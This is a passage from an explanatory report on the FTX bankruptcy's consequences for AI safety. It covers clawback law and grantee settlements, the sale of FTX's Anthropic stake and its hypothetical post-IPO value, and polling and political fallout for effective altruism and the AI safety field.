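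As of Open Philanthropy's March 2024 update, the scheme had paid $753,162 to help individual Future Fund grantees change careers or find other work. This total excludes grants to organisations. Open Philanthropy also lifted the pause on new commitments, according to Longterm Wiki, and worked out a new bar for funding.

### How an estate can reclaim a gift

In the first days of the bankruptcy, Open Philanthropy's managing counsel explained in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022) that grantees risked two kinds of clawback.

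A preference claim covers payments made in the 90 days before the filing, here from about mid-August 2022. The rule stops a failing company from paying its favourite creditors in full and leaving nothing for the rest. The counsel expected the estate to ask for money back from anyone FTX had paid in that period. A reader who had spoken to other lawyers understood them to think such claims were very unlikely to apply to Future Fund grantees. They may have reasoned that the rule applies to payments that repay debts, which ordinary gifts don't do.

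A fraudulent transfer claim reaches back two years, to November 2020, and so covers every grant the Future Fund made. The estate can bring one if the company moved money to cheat its creditors. It can also do so without proving intent, if the company was insolvent and got much less than it paid for. Neither kind of claim requires that the recipient did anything wrong or knew about the fraud.

A recipient who acted in good faith can usually keep the payment to the extent that it gave the company something of value in return. For example, a landlord who took rent from FTX had provided office space in return. A charity may have done excellent research with its grant, but that research brought no money back to FTX. Charities can best argue that the grants improved FTX's reputation, and that courts generally presume a company had sensible business reasons for its decisions. That argument is weak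 in a fraud case, because FTX's good reputation helped attract the customers who lost their deposits.

A 1998 federal law protects some charitable gifts from clawbacks, but it doesn't cover gifts by companies or gifts meant to cheat creditors. Charities have complained about this, and some judges who felt bound to rule against them have called for a change. But if gifts were safe from clawbacks, the owners of a failing company could rush its remaining cash to their favourite causes. A charity that has spent a stolen gift has also done at least some of its work with the money, while the people it was stolen from have received nothing.

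It is no defence to have spent the money already. A grantee could owe the estate more than it had in the bank.

### One grantee's runway

A hypothetical research group spends $100,000 a month and has budgeted $1.8 million for the next 18 months. FTX has promised half of this and not yet paid it. The other $900,000 is in the bank, but $300,000 of that came from an earlier Future Fund grant, so FTX's bankruptcy estate may reclaim it.

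| What happens | Money the group can spend | Runway |
|---|---|---|
| FTX pays everything and reclaims nothing | $1,800,000 | 18 months |
| The promised half never arrives | $900,000 | 9 months |
| The group also sets aside the earlier grant | $600,000 | 6 months |
| It returns half of the earlier grant and pays a lawyer $50,000 | $700,000 | 7 months |

The new runway is the planned number of months times the share of the money that FTX had not promised, times the share of the remaining money that is safe. Here that is 18 × 1/2 × 2/3, or 6 months.

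The estate had two years from the bankruptcy to sue, so a cautious director could have left $300,000 untouched until November 2024, six months after the group's original plan was to end. If the group decided earlier, it risked either returning money it might have been legally entitled to keep or spending money it might later have to repay.

Suppose instead that the group had already spent the $300,000, and that the $900,000 in the bank came from other donors. If the estate demanded full repayment, the group would still have only enough money for six months, but donations meant for research would go to FTX's creditors. New donors would have good reason to wait until the claim was settled.

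### Who paid the money back

FTX's companies had made more than 1,200 charitable donations. The estate's lawyers pursued the largest first and concluded that the smallest were not worth the cost. By May 2024 they had recovered about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing any of them, according to *FTX Examiner Report*, a summary of findings by an independent, court-appointed examiner. But the lawyers had also sent letters to many people with grants of less than $50,000, who could not know whether their grants were too small to sue over.

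The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on making AI systems do what people intend, had received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), it concluded that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, regardless of the law, and set it aside. The decision was easier than most because the center had spent little of the grant and had other supporters who were happy to fill the gap. It acknowledged that the question was harder for groups that had spent their grants on projects they would not otherwise have started. By 2024 it had returned the money, less its legal and administrative costs.

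The largest known settlement by a group close to the field came from Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours and other projects. In late 2023 the charities paid the estate $26,786,503, the full amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, according to Effective Ventures' *EV updates*. This was almost two fifths of the $70 million the estate had collected by May 2024.

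Other figures for this settlement are smaller because they cover only one of the two charities. *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations* (Cameron, 2023) describes the American part. *Charity Inquiry* (2024), by the Charity Commission for England and Wales, puts the British part at $4,246,503, which leaves $22.54 million of the total for the American charity. Most of the American sum corresponded to grants for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview, and about $750,000 to grants for the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individual AI safety researchers among others.

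Effective Ventures promised that ordinary donations would not pay for the settlement. The money came either from FTX or from donors who had knowingly agreed to fund the settlement. Another patron may therefore have borne some of the loss.

The Charity Commission found that the British trustees had acted quickly to protect the charity's money. But two of them also had roles at the FTX Foundation or the Future Fund, and it was not always clear which organisation they were acting for. The charity had given its trustees no formal training on conflicts of interest, and had begun requiring new trustees to disclose them only in October 2022, a month before the collapse. The Commission found no evidence that either man had acted against the charity's interests, and both resigned during the inquiry.

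The Center for AI Safety received at least $6.5 million from FTX in 2022, about five times as much as the Alignment Research Center. In October 2023, FTX's bankruptcy estate asked the court for permission to subpoena the center for information about the payments and any contracts, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). The request was part of the estate's ongoing investigation and was not yet a lawsuit to recover the money.

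The FTX estate sued Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong and a similar site for AI alignment researchers, and Lightcone's parent charity, the Center for Applied Rationality. PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) lists the case as a fraudulent transfer claim filed on 13 May 2024. The estate wanted $5 million, which it said had helped to buy a former hotel in Berkeley, according to Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue*.

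Lightcone said instead that it had received about $4 million in grants and had spent nearly all of it on its offices and websites before FTX failed. FTX had paid the other $1 million to a third party as a deposit on the hotel, and Lightcone said it had never owned that money. FTX had made six payments between March and October 2022. Three of them fell within the 90 days before the bankruptcy, but all six were recent enough for a fraudulent transfer claim.

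Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, said he offered the estate about $700,000 of the roughly $900,000 Lightcone had, and that the estate refused without a counter-offer. He had asked Open Philanthropy for money to return to creditors, but it declined. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from Tallinn, gave Lightcone barely enough to cover its existing debts. Habryka also ignored some of the estate's early messages on the advice of several lawyers, and later thought this was a mistake.

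Before the collapse he had warned colleagues that Bankman-Fried had a reputation for dishonesty. He took the grants anyway, partly because he thought this would leave better donors with more money for other projects. That reasoning depended on Lightcone keeping the money. When the estate wanted it back, Lightcone had to turn to those same donors.

| Recipient | FTX money received | What happened |
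|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures, both charities | $26,786,503 in 2022 | Returned an equal sum in settlements in 2023 |
| Center for AI Safety | At least $6.5 million in 2022 | The estate sought a subpoena in October 2023 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | About $4 million by its own account, $5 million by the estate's | Offered about $700,000; the estate sued in May 2024 |
| GiveWell, through another charity | $1.5 million | Returned $625,000 in May 2024 |
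| Alignment Research Center | $1.25 million | Returned the grant, less costs, by 2024 |

The estate would sometimes accept less than the full amount, as it did with GiveWell, which is not an AI safety group. Before FTX failed, GiveWell had passed its grant on to charities it recommends. The estate proposed that GiveWell and the intermediary each repay half, less their costs, and GiveWell used its own unrestricted funds so that nobody would try to recover the money from those charities. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university research on threats to humanity, also settled and returned everything it had received from FTX.

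For most other grantees the threat ended in November 2024, when the estate's deadline to file new suits passed. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* notes that the deadline did not protect grantees the estate had already sued, or those who had signed agreements giving it more time. A grantee in New Zealand pointed out that other countries' laws might allow longer. Another recipient, now probably safe, gave the whole grant to charities that help the world's poorest people.

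By then the estate clearly had little need for the charities' money. In October 2024 the court approved a plan to repay FTX's customers ahead of government regulators, as Claims Journal reported in *FTX Cleared to Repay Billions in Settlements After Bankruptcy Plan OK* (2024). The estate expected to have as much as $16.3 billion to distribute and owed customers and other private creditors about $11 billion. The $70 million from nonprofits was less than half of one per cent of the $16.3 billion.

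Most customers were due to receive about 118% of what their accounts had been worth on the day of the bankruptcy. Many still lost out, because cryptocurrency prices had risen so much since then that their original holdings would have been worth more. The estate's lawyers could not have known in early 2023 how much its assets would sell for, but the clawbacks used up a great deal of small research groups' time and money and did little for the customers FTX had defrauded.

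### Closures, recoveries and the missing money

Most of the AI safety organisations with large FTX grants survived. The Alignment Research Center had other donors, and the Center for AI Safety became one of the best-known groups in the field. Lightcone Infrastructure came closer to failing. By early 2023 it had run out of money, and until about the third quarter of that year it owed more than it had. It also closed its shared offices in early 2023, but it was already renovating the Berkeley hotel to replace them, so the loss of FTX's money may not have been the only reason.

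Effective Ventures survived the settlement but decided to break itself up. It had let new projects start quickly by housing them in a shared legal entity, but this also meant that a claim against the charity threatened all of them. It announced that the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and its other projects would become separate organisations over the next one to two years.

The damage was probably worst among people who left little public trace. Nearly half of the fund's first 262 grants were for less than $50,000, and many recipients were individuals who would have been trying AI safety work for the first time. Organisations that lost a grant could apply elsewhere, but individuals who took other jobs instead do not appear on any list of closures.

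The field lost more from the future grants it never received than from the money it returned. The Future Fund's $30 million for AI safety over eight and a half months comes to about $42 million a year. Some of the $30 million was only promised, and the fund might have slowed down, but grantees who expected 2023 to resemble 2022 had reason to plan on roughly that much. An honest FTX might not have given as much, since the company had been spending its customers' deposits.

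How much total funding fell between 2022 and 2024 depends mostly on how much of the gap Open Philanthropy filled. Its spending on these areas had been rising, and it expected the work to keep growing, but it was also holding applicants to a higher standard. Even if Open Philanthropy's own grants grew, the field very likely received less in 2023 than it would have if the Future Fund had stayed solvent.

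Some of what FTX started outlived it. Lightcone turned the Berkeley hotel into a conference centre called Lighthaven. The renovation cost $7 million to $8 million. Tallinn lent part of the money, and most of the rest came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Habryka guesses that the project was worth doing in hindsight, but that nobody would have been willing to take the risk without FTX.

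## FTX's stake in Anthropic and its sale

Bankman-Fried put far more money into Anthropic than into all his grants for AI safety. Dario Amodei had recently left OpenAI to start the company, which makes the Claude models. He and Bankman-Fried were both worried about powerful AI, and mutual acquaintances introduced them, according to Grigera Naón's *Sam Bankman-Fried's former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (2026). Alameda committed $500 million to Anthropic in October 2021, according to *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu.

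### A large stake without votes

The money went into Anthropic's Series B, its second main funding round. Anthropic announced the round in April 2022 at $580 million, so Bankman-Fried's companies supplied about 86% of it. They received 44.54 million shares at roughly $11.23 each, or 13.56% of the company. At that price, Anthropic was worth about $3.7 billion, slightly more than the $3.4 billion given in Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors*.

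The shares carried no votes, according to cryptonewz (2024), a site that reproduces CoinDesk's reporting. Bankman-Fried could therefore own more than an eighth of Anthropic without a vote on how it was run. This restriction became more important after FTX failed, because with voting shares the bankruptcy estate would have been selling influence over a leading AI developer to the highest bidder.

Anthropic fared far better in FTX's bankruptcy than FTX's grantees did. It had given shares in return for the $500 million, so the estate could sell the shares instead of trying to claw the money back.

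### The 2024 sale

The estate first tried to sell the stake in June 2023 and failed, which turned out to be lucky. Notice (2024), a firm that estimates share prices for private companies, estimated that Anthropic's shares were worth $30 each at the end of 2023, up almost 97% in three months. A buyer in mid-2023 would probably have paid about half that.

On 22 February 2024 the bankruptcy court gave the estate permission to sell. By then the stake had shrunk to 7.84% of Anthropic because the company had issued more shares, according to cryptonewz's *FTX Estate Can Sell Near 8% Stake in AI StartUp Anthropic* (2024). In March the estate filed to sell about two thirds of its holding for $884 million, as Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* reported. The largest buyer was ATIC Third International Investment Company, a fund tied to the government of Abu Dhabi, which agreed to pay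 $500 million for 16.7 million shares, or $30 each. Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried had his first job, took nearly $100 million, and funds managed by Fidelity took more than $44 million. cryptonewz (2024) also lists the Ford Foundation among the buyers.

About two months later the estate sold the remaining third for $452 million. The two sales brought in about $1.34 billion from all the buyers combined, or 2.7 times what Alameda had paid. Grigera Naón mistakenly attributes the whole amount to Jane Street.

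The price was reasonable given what anyone knew in early 2024, though Bankman-Fried has criticised the administrators for selling. Anthropic's January 2024 funding round valued the company at $18.1 billion, which made the estate's 7.84% stake worth $1.42 billion, and the estate accepted about 6% less. The second sale, of the last third of the stake, is easier to criticise. The estate seems to have received $30 a share again, although Notice's estimate for that quarter had risen to about $37, which would have brought in roughly $105 million more. However, prices for private shares are based on few trades, and sellers of large blocks usually have to accept a discount.

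### What the shares would have been worth

Anthropic sold shares to its first public investors at $83 each, and trading began on 19 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). A month earlier, EconoTimes' *FTX Estate's Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) calculated the $117.6 billion as 7.84% of a hypothetical $1.5 trillion valuation. The article acknowledges that this figure ignores later dilution, the fall in an existing owner's share when a company issues new stock. For example, if a company with 100 shares issues another 100 to other people, an owner of 8 shares goes from holding 8% of the company to 4%.

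The remaining share can be worked out by multiplying 7.84% by the fraction that existing owners kept at each new issue:

- In September 2025, Anthropic (2025) raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion, which included the new money. The new investors got 7.1% of the company, so existing owners kept 92.9% of their previous share.
- In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) raised $65 billion at $965 billion, and existing owners kept 93.3%.
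- At the listing, Anthropic issued about 1.1 billion shares to the public. It also sold $26 billion of non-voting stock to business partners, according to Tomlin (2026), in *Anthropic goes public in one of the largest IPOs ever*. Existing owners kept about 92%.

These three issues alone would have reduced FTX's 7.84% to about 6.3%. The real reduction was much greater, because Anthropic also held other funding rounds, gave shares to its staff and borrowed from Amazon and Google through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for stock at a preset price. Amazon's notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), so a fairly small loan became a very large number of shares.

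Counting FTX's shares avoids the need to find every share issue. Published prices imply that Anthropic split each old share into ten before it listed. Forge's *Anthropic stock* gives a price of $589.01 for the May 2026 round, whereas *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) counts about 240 million shares for each founder, which at $14 billion is roughly $58 a share. FTX's 44.54 million old shares would therefore be about 445 million new ones.

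The share count depends on whether it includes stock Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. The first row of the table uses Amazon's holding of 1.94 billion shares, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO* (2026) puts at 14.6% of the company. The last row uses Grigera Naón's valuation of about $1.4 trillion at a share price of $78, and it probably includes staff awards as well as unconverted notes.

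| Shares counted | Total | FTX's former share | Anthropic's value at $83 | Value of FTX's former stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares already issued | 13.3 billion | 3.4% | $1.10 trillion | $37 billion |
| Also all of Amazon's remaining notes | 14.9 billion | 3.0% | $1.24 trillion | $37 billion |
| Also staff awards and other promised stock | About 18 billion | 2.5% | $1.49 trillion | $37 billion |

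The value of the stake is the same in every row because a wider count lowers FTX's percentage and raises the company's value in the same proportion. Multiplying the 3.4% in the first row by the $1.49 trillion in the last gives about $50 billion, which is too high. EconoTimes' figure of $117.6 billion is about three times too high because it combines a percentage from January 2024 with a valuation from late 2026.

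The estimate depends more on the share price than on the share count used. Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026) valued the stake at $43.3 billion, about 32 times what the estate received, using the first day's closing price of $97.17. At the next day's close of $88.91, reported in Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the stake would have been worth $39.6 billion. A reasonable range for those first days is therefore $37 billion to $43 billion.

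Nobody could have sold the whole stake at once for that much. The stake would have been about 40% as large as the public offering, and selling it quickly would have pushed the price down. FTX's customers would also have had to wait more than two extra years for part of their money, with no way of knowing in 2024 that Anthropic would do so well.

### Was it AI safety's money?

If the estate had kept the shares, AI safety groups would have had no claim on the profit. FTX's customer accounts were $8 billion short when it failed, and the estate's first duty was to its creditors. Axios raised the possibility in early 2024 that anything left after creditors were paid in full might go to the venture capital firms that had invested around $2 billion in FTX. The shares belonged to Bankman-Fried's companies, which had not pledged them to a charity. Even if he had given them to one in 2022, the estate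 could have tried to claw them back.

It is also hard to call the original $500 million Bankman-Fried's to give, because prosecutors established that it came from FTX's customers, according to Huxiu. He still denies wrongdoing. He called FTX "a legitimate and successful business" in an October 2026 interview (McKay, 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried Wants Out of Prison Right Now, Pretty Please*), and his lawyers are contesting an order to forfeit $11 billion. An appeals court upheld his conviction in June 2026. His petition to the US Supreme Court was still pending in late October, according to YesPress' *Sam Bankman-Fried and the price of being believed* (2026). Unless he wins there, the profit on the shares is best understood as a return on customers' money.

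Still, the sale was arguably a loss to the field. Bankman-Fried had said publicly that he was getting rich in order to give his fortune away, and the Future Fund did give out money very quickly. If he had kept shares worth $37 billion, given away half, and put 15% of that gift toward AI, the same share as in the Future Fund's first grants, AI safety would have received about $2.8 billion. That is more than ninety times what the Future Fund had earmarked for it. Even a one in ten chance of such a gift would have been worth $280 million on average.

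That chance was probably much smaller than one in ten. For Bankman-Fried to have kept the shares until 2026, FTX would have had to hide its losses for another four years or find $500 million honestly in 2021. An honest FTX might have bought a much smaller stake or none. His stated intentions are also weak evidence of what he would have done with the money, since he spent customers' money on expensive houses and political donations as well as on charity. If he had kept the fraud going, any gain for AI safety would have come at the expense of the people he had defrauded. The field lost a remote chance of a very large gift, so $37 billion greatly overstates its loss.

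### Could Anthropic have done without him?

In 2021 Anthropic had about 40 employees and had not yet released Claude. Its first funding round, which Tallinn led that May and Moskovitz joined, raised $124 million, a quarter of what Bankman-Fried later invested. Unlike OpenAI and DeepMind, Anthropic had no large cloud company behind it. Anjney Midha, an early investor, recalled approaching 22 investment firms in 2021 and being refused by 21, according to Huxiu. His account suggests that few investors were competing to finance the company, though investors like to tell such stories after a success, and a firm that refused in 2021 might have invested in 2022.

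This had changed by September 2023, when Amazon said it would invest up to $4 billion, as Blockworks' *FTX wants to unload $1.4B Anthropic stake* notes. That was up to eight times what Bankman-Fried had invested less than two years earlier. In between, OpenAI had released ChatGPT, whose popularity made investors much keener on AI companies. Anthropic could not have counted on that in early 2022. Without Bankman-Fried, it would probably have raised less, perhaps from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others who already knew the founders. It might also have turned to a cloud company sooner, when it had less bargaining power.

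A different investor might also have asked for more control. Bankman-Fried accepted non-voting shares, so the founders could raise half a billion dollars without giving him formal power over the company. Amazon and Google also hold non-voting stock, but they agreed to that after Anthropic had become much more attractive to investors.

Huxiu concludes that Bankman-Fried's $500 million carried Anthropic through its hardest early period. That seems right, since the company was trying to compete with much richer laboratories and had little other money for staff and computers. How much of its later growth depended on that period is harder to judge. Its revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and by then it had raised many times that $500 million from other investors. Anthropic would most likely have survived without him but taken longer to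 become a leading laboratory.

Whether that delay would have helped or harmed AI safety depends on the same trade-off as xAI's entry into the race. Anthropic has a stronger case than xAI because it reached the front and has better safety grades, but its success has put more pressure on OpenAI and Google to move quickly. Bankman-Fried's investment also helped create other people's fortunes, and Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give most of theirs away.

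## Damage to reputation and political standing

Bankman-Fried was effective altruism's best-known donor, and the movement supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. His fraud could have hurt the field in ways that new funding would not repair. The public might have come to distrust the field, people inside the movement might have become demoralized, and politicians might have used the scandal against them. Pollsters measured public trust and morale within the movement, but they asked about effective altruism, not AI safety. The evidence on politicians comes from press reports and speeches and is harder to interpret.

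### The public

Seven months before FTX failed, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the movement, tested how many Americans had heard of effective altruism. According to its report, *How many people have heard of effective altruism?*, the pollsters showed 6,130 adults a long list of terms, asked which ones they knew, and had everyone who picked "effective altruism" explain it. They marked the explanations once loosely and once strictly, because many people can guess the meaning from the two words. Even the strict figure was probably too high, because about a tenth of those who passed also claimed to know "gastronomic realism", a term hardly anyone has heard of.

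The same organisation ran similar polls after the collapse. It published them as *Pulse 2024* and the second wave of Pulse, which surveyed about 5,600 adults in early 2025.

| US adults | April 2022 | July to September 2024 | February to April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could explain effective altruism, loose marking | 6.7% | 2% | 1% to 2% |
| Could explain it, strict marking | 2.6% | Under 1% | About 1% or less |
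| Positive view, among those who could explain it | No comparable figure | 51% to 70% | 65% to 70% |
| Negative view, among those who could explain it | No comparable figure | 22% to 38% | 20% to 28% |
| Had heard of FTX | No comparable figure | 19% | 16% |
| Had heard of Bankman-Fried | No comparable figure | 22% | 20% |

The fall in awareness after 2022 is probably due to stricter scoring, since by 2025 the pollsters were rejecting definitions that people had copied from websites. But the figures rule out a surge in notoriety. At least ten times as many Americans had heard of Bankman-Fried as could explain the movement he gave to, and most people never connected the two.

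The FTX scandal may have done some harm among people who passed the strict test. In the 2025 poll, they gave effective altruism an average rating of 4.4 if they had heard of FTX and 5.6 if they had not. This is weak evidence of cause, because people who remember a cryptocurrency fraud may have been warier of rich donors to begin with. The group was also only 56 people, or one per cent of 5,600, so the apparent recovery between 2024 and 2025 could easily be chance.

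*How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a June 2023 summary, reports a similar result for students. Of 233 who had come across effective altruism, only 13 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. One reader objected that the interviewers had asked what the term meant and where students first heard it. Someone who learned of the movement in 2020 and came to despise it in 2022 could answer both truthfully without mentioning FTX.

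A bigger gap is that nobody surveyed the small groups that matter most to AI safety, such as machine learning researchers and congressional staff. The same summary reports claims that people in policy were unusually alarmed by FTX. It calls this plausible but suggests that such people probably overestimated how closely outsiders follow the movement's troubles.

### The movement's own members

People inside the movement reacted immediately. Kahn reported that week that MacAskill had written of his rage at Bankman-Fried and his "self-hatred" for having believed him. Moskovitz wrote that effective altruism had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's conduct or given him a convenient excuse for it, and that either was bad.

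Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* covers 1,312 members who answered in December 2022. On a ten-point scale, they rated their satisfaction with the community an average of 0.54 points lower than they recalled it being at the start of November. Memory can exaggerate such a change, but ratings given at the time in the annual survey, which had opened before the collapse, also fell.

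Readers disagreed about whether half a point was a large drop. One pointed out that someone whose satisfaction is 3 out of 10 has probably left and won't fill in the survey, so in practice averages only range from about 7 to 9.5. A breakdown in the comments on the June 2023 summary supports taking the drop seriously. Of 951 people who gave both ratings, 43% gave a lower one for December, 53% the same and 4% a higher one. Two thirds of those who gave a lower rating lowered it by one point.

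In the December survey, 31% of members said they had substantially lost trust in effective altruism's public figures or leaders, and 25% said the crisis had given them concerns about the movement's principles. 38% were less likely to associate themselves with the movement in public. Members who prioritized long-term dangers, including AI, were less worried than those who prioritized global poverty, and less keen to see the community change.

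Recruitment suffered too. The rate of new pledges at Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, was about 70% lower in 2023 than in 2022. The movement's main newsletter gained nearly 300 subscribers a month before FTX collapsed and lost about 150 a month afterwards. Not all of the decline can be explained by disgust at the fraud, because FTX had also paid for outreach and a widely publicised book by MacAskill had drawn extra attention in the second half of 2022.

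Average satisfaction among members of the effective altruism community was 7.11 in 2024, compared with 7.26 in 2020, a difference that could be due to chance. The averages exclude people who quit in anger. In a smaller survey of 398 members at the end of 2023, 31% said they had stopped referring to effective altruism by name while still promoting its projects.

That probably spared AI safety some of the damage, because the field has its own name and people can work in it without belonging to the movement. Fundraisers who spoke to big donors in 2023 similarly thought that giving to particular causes had hardly changed, apart from the loss of FTX, though a couple of donors had become more cautious about paying to build the movement.

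### The charge that AI safety is a billionaires' project

The most damaging political story about AI safety's money appeared eleven months after FTX failed, and it was mainly about Open Philanthropy, a donor that had stayed in the field. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported for Politico that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI specialists in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had in effect created in 2022. Three senators leading the work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow on their staff. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to have a licence for advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

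Open Philanthropy had also given more than $15 million that year to RAND, and $97 million since 2019 to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Open Philanthropy had personal and financial ties to the companies that new laws would regulate. It had granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, a senior Open Philanthropy employee sat on Anthropic's board, and Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

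Critics with very different politics took up the report. Fortune (2023) described the influence as covert. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) complained that the network was writing policy to suit Silicon Valley, while the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation presented it as the work of left-wing billionaires.

The charge is most convincing if it assumes that every donor and fellow sincerely fears a catastrophe. The donors still decide which experts a busy senator hears from, and Congress may pass only one major law on AI before it moves on. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote a White House blueprint on AI and civil rights, told Bordelon that many in Washington expected just "one shot". Attention to human extinction could then crowd out bias, privacy and copyright, where AI is already doing harm. A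 licensing law might also protect the few companies able to comply with it, including two with links to the donors. Voters would have trouble seeing any of this, because the donors paid the fellows through an organisation few people had heard of.

Horizon and Open Philanthropy had good answers to parts of this. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay for staff in government, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also funds congressional fellows. Horizon said it did not choose which offices fellows joined or require them to believe in long-term AI risks. Some of the fellows Bordelon counted had little to do with AI law. One senator's office said its fellow mostly worked on biotechnology, and an aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked mostly on a law that subsidised chip factories. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy.

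On licensing, Open Philanthropy argued that rules aimed only at the most powerful models would burden rich companies and leave smaller ones alone. Many experts told Bordelon that licensing would hurt smaller companies more, since a big company can absorb a fixed cost more easily. Altman had urged Congress to adopt licensing, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". The next year OpenAI, Google and Meta all fought California's SB 1047, which applied only to very expensive models, so they probably didn't expect it to shield them from competitors.

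The replies on secrecy were much weaker. Open Philanthropy would not tell Bordelon how much it had spent on the fellows since its first grant of nearly $3 million, and Horizon did not answer when he asked how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later reported that Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023 alone. Open Philanthropy and Horizon both said they did not screen applicants for their beliefs, but in an August 2022 document Open Philanthropy had said the programme would consider people who shared its interest in catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy also said there that it valued ideological diversity, so the document doesn't prove that anyone was screened out, but it gave critics a reason to doubt the denials.

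Almost none of this depended on Bankman-Fried, whom Bordelon's report mentions as the disgraced founder who had made effective altruism famous. The report would probably have appeared in much the same form if FTX had never existed. Critics drew their facts from Moskovitz's grants, though the scandal also gave them a memorable villain.

### David Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending the rules to one's own advantage, and Sacks blamed Anthropic for a wave of state laws that he thought were hurting startups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many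 areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

A month later, Sacks wrote that Americans distrusted AI because of a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by billionaires such as Bankman-Fried and Moskovitz (Fortune, 2025). He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had listed hundreds of groups calling for strict regulation or a halt and traced much of their money to a few donors. As evidence that "propaganda money" had changed opinion, he cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI would do more good than harm, against 39% in the United States.

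Weiss-Blatt's point about a small circle of donors is well founded, but the claim about public opinion is poorly supported. China and the United States differ in their press, their government and their recent economic growth, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of some nonprofits' budgets. Bankman-Fried also played only a small part. The roughly $30 million that the Future Fund had earmarked for AI safety is 3% of $1 billion, and the fund stopped paying in 2022. His $500 million investment in Anthropic bought shares in an AI developer, so it is hard to count as funding for propaganda against AI.

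Sacks later softened his view of Anthropic's motives. According to MRC Free Speech America (2026), he repeated on a podcast in March 2026 that the company wanted a "permissioning regime" for chips and models, but conceded that its motive might be ideology rather than keeping out competitors. That concession removes most of the accusation of regulatory capture and leaves an ordinary disagreement about how much to regulate.

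His own interests invite the same suspicion. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), from a group that monitors officials' ties to business, describes him as an investor with extensive holdings in AI and cryptocurrency who steered policy to benefit the industry. These interests don't refute his arguments, just as Moskovitz's shares don't refute the case for AI safety.

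### What Thiel and Musk did with political power

Thiel gave $15 million to a political committee that backed JD Vance in Ohio's 2022 Senate race. Vance had earlier worked for one of Thiel's investment firms. In February 2025, three weeks after becoming vice president, he told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

Thiel may have influenced that speech, since he had been warning for years that fear of AI would lead to global control, but many people around Trump shared Vance's view for reasons of their own. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) describes a durable marriage of convenience between Trump's movement and Silicon Valley. Sacks, Thiel and Musk know one another from PayPal, but that does not show who persuaded whom. Thiel, a former patron of AI safety, spent about nine times as much on Vance, who dismissed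 the subject, as he had ever given to MIRI.

Musk had more direct power because he led the Department of Government Efficiency, which pushed federal agencies to dismiss staff, from January to May 2025. One of those agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, housed the US AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models. In February, news outlets reported that the agency was preparing to dismiss about 500 people and that the institute might lose much of its staff. In March, the agency dismissed only around 70 employees in total, all recently hired.

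The clearest change to the institute came in June 2025, after Musk had left the government, when the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety". Musk's cuts may have removed some of its staff and frightened others away, but they targeted recent hires throughout the government, so they are not evidence that he singled out the institute. By May 2026 the center had agreements to test models from five companies, including Musk's.

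### Standing in Washington in 2026

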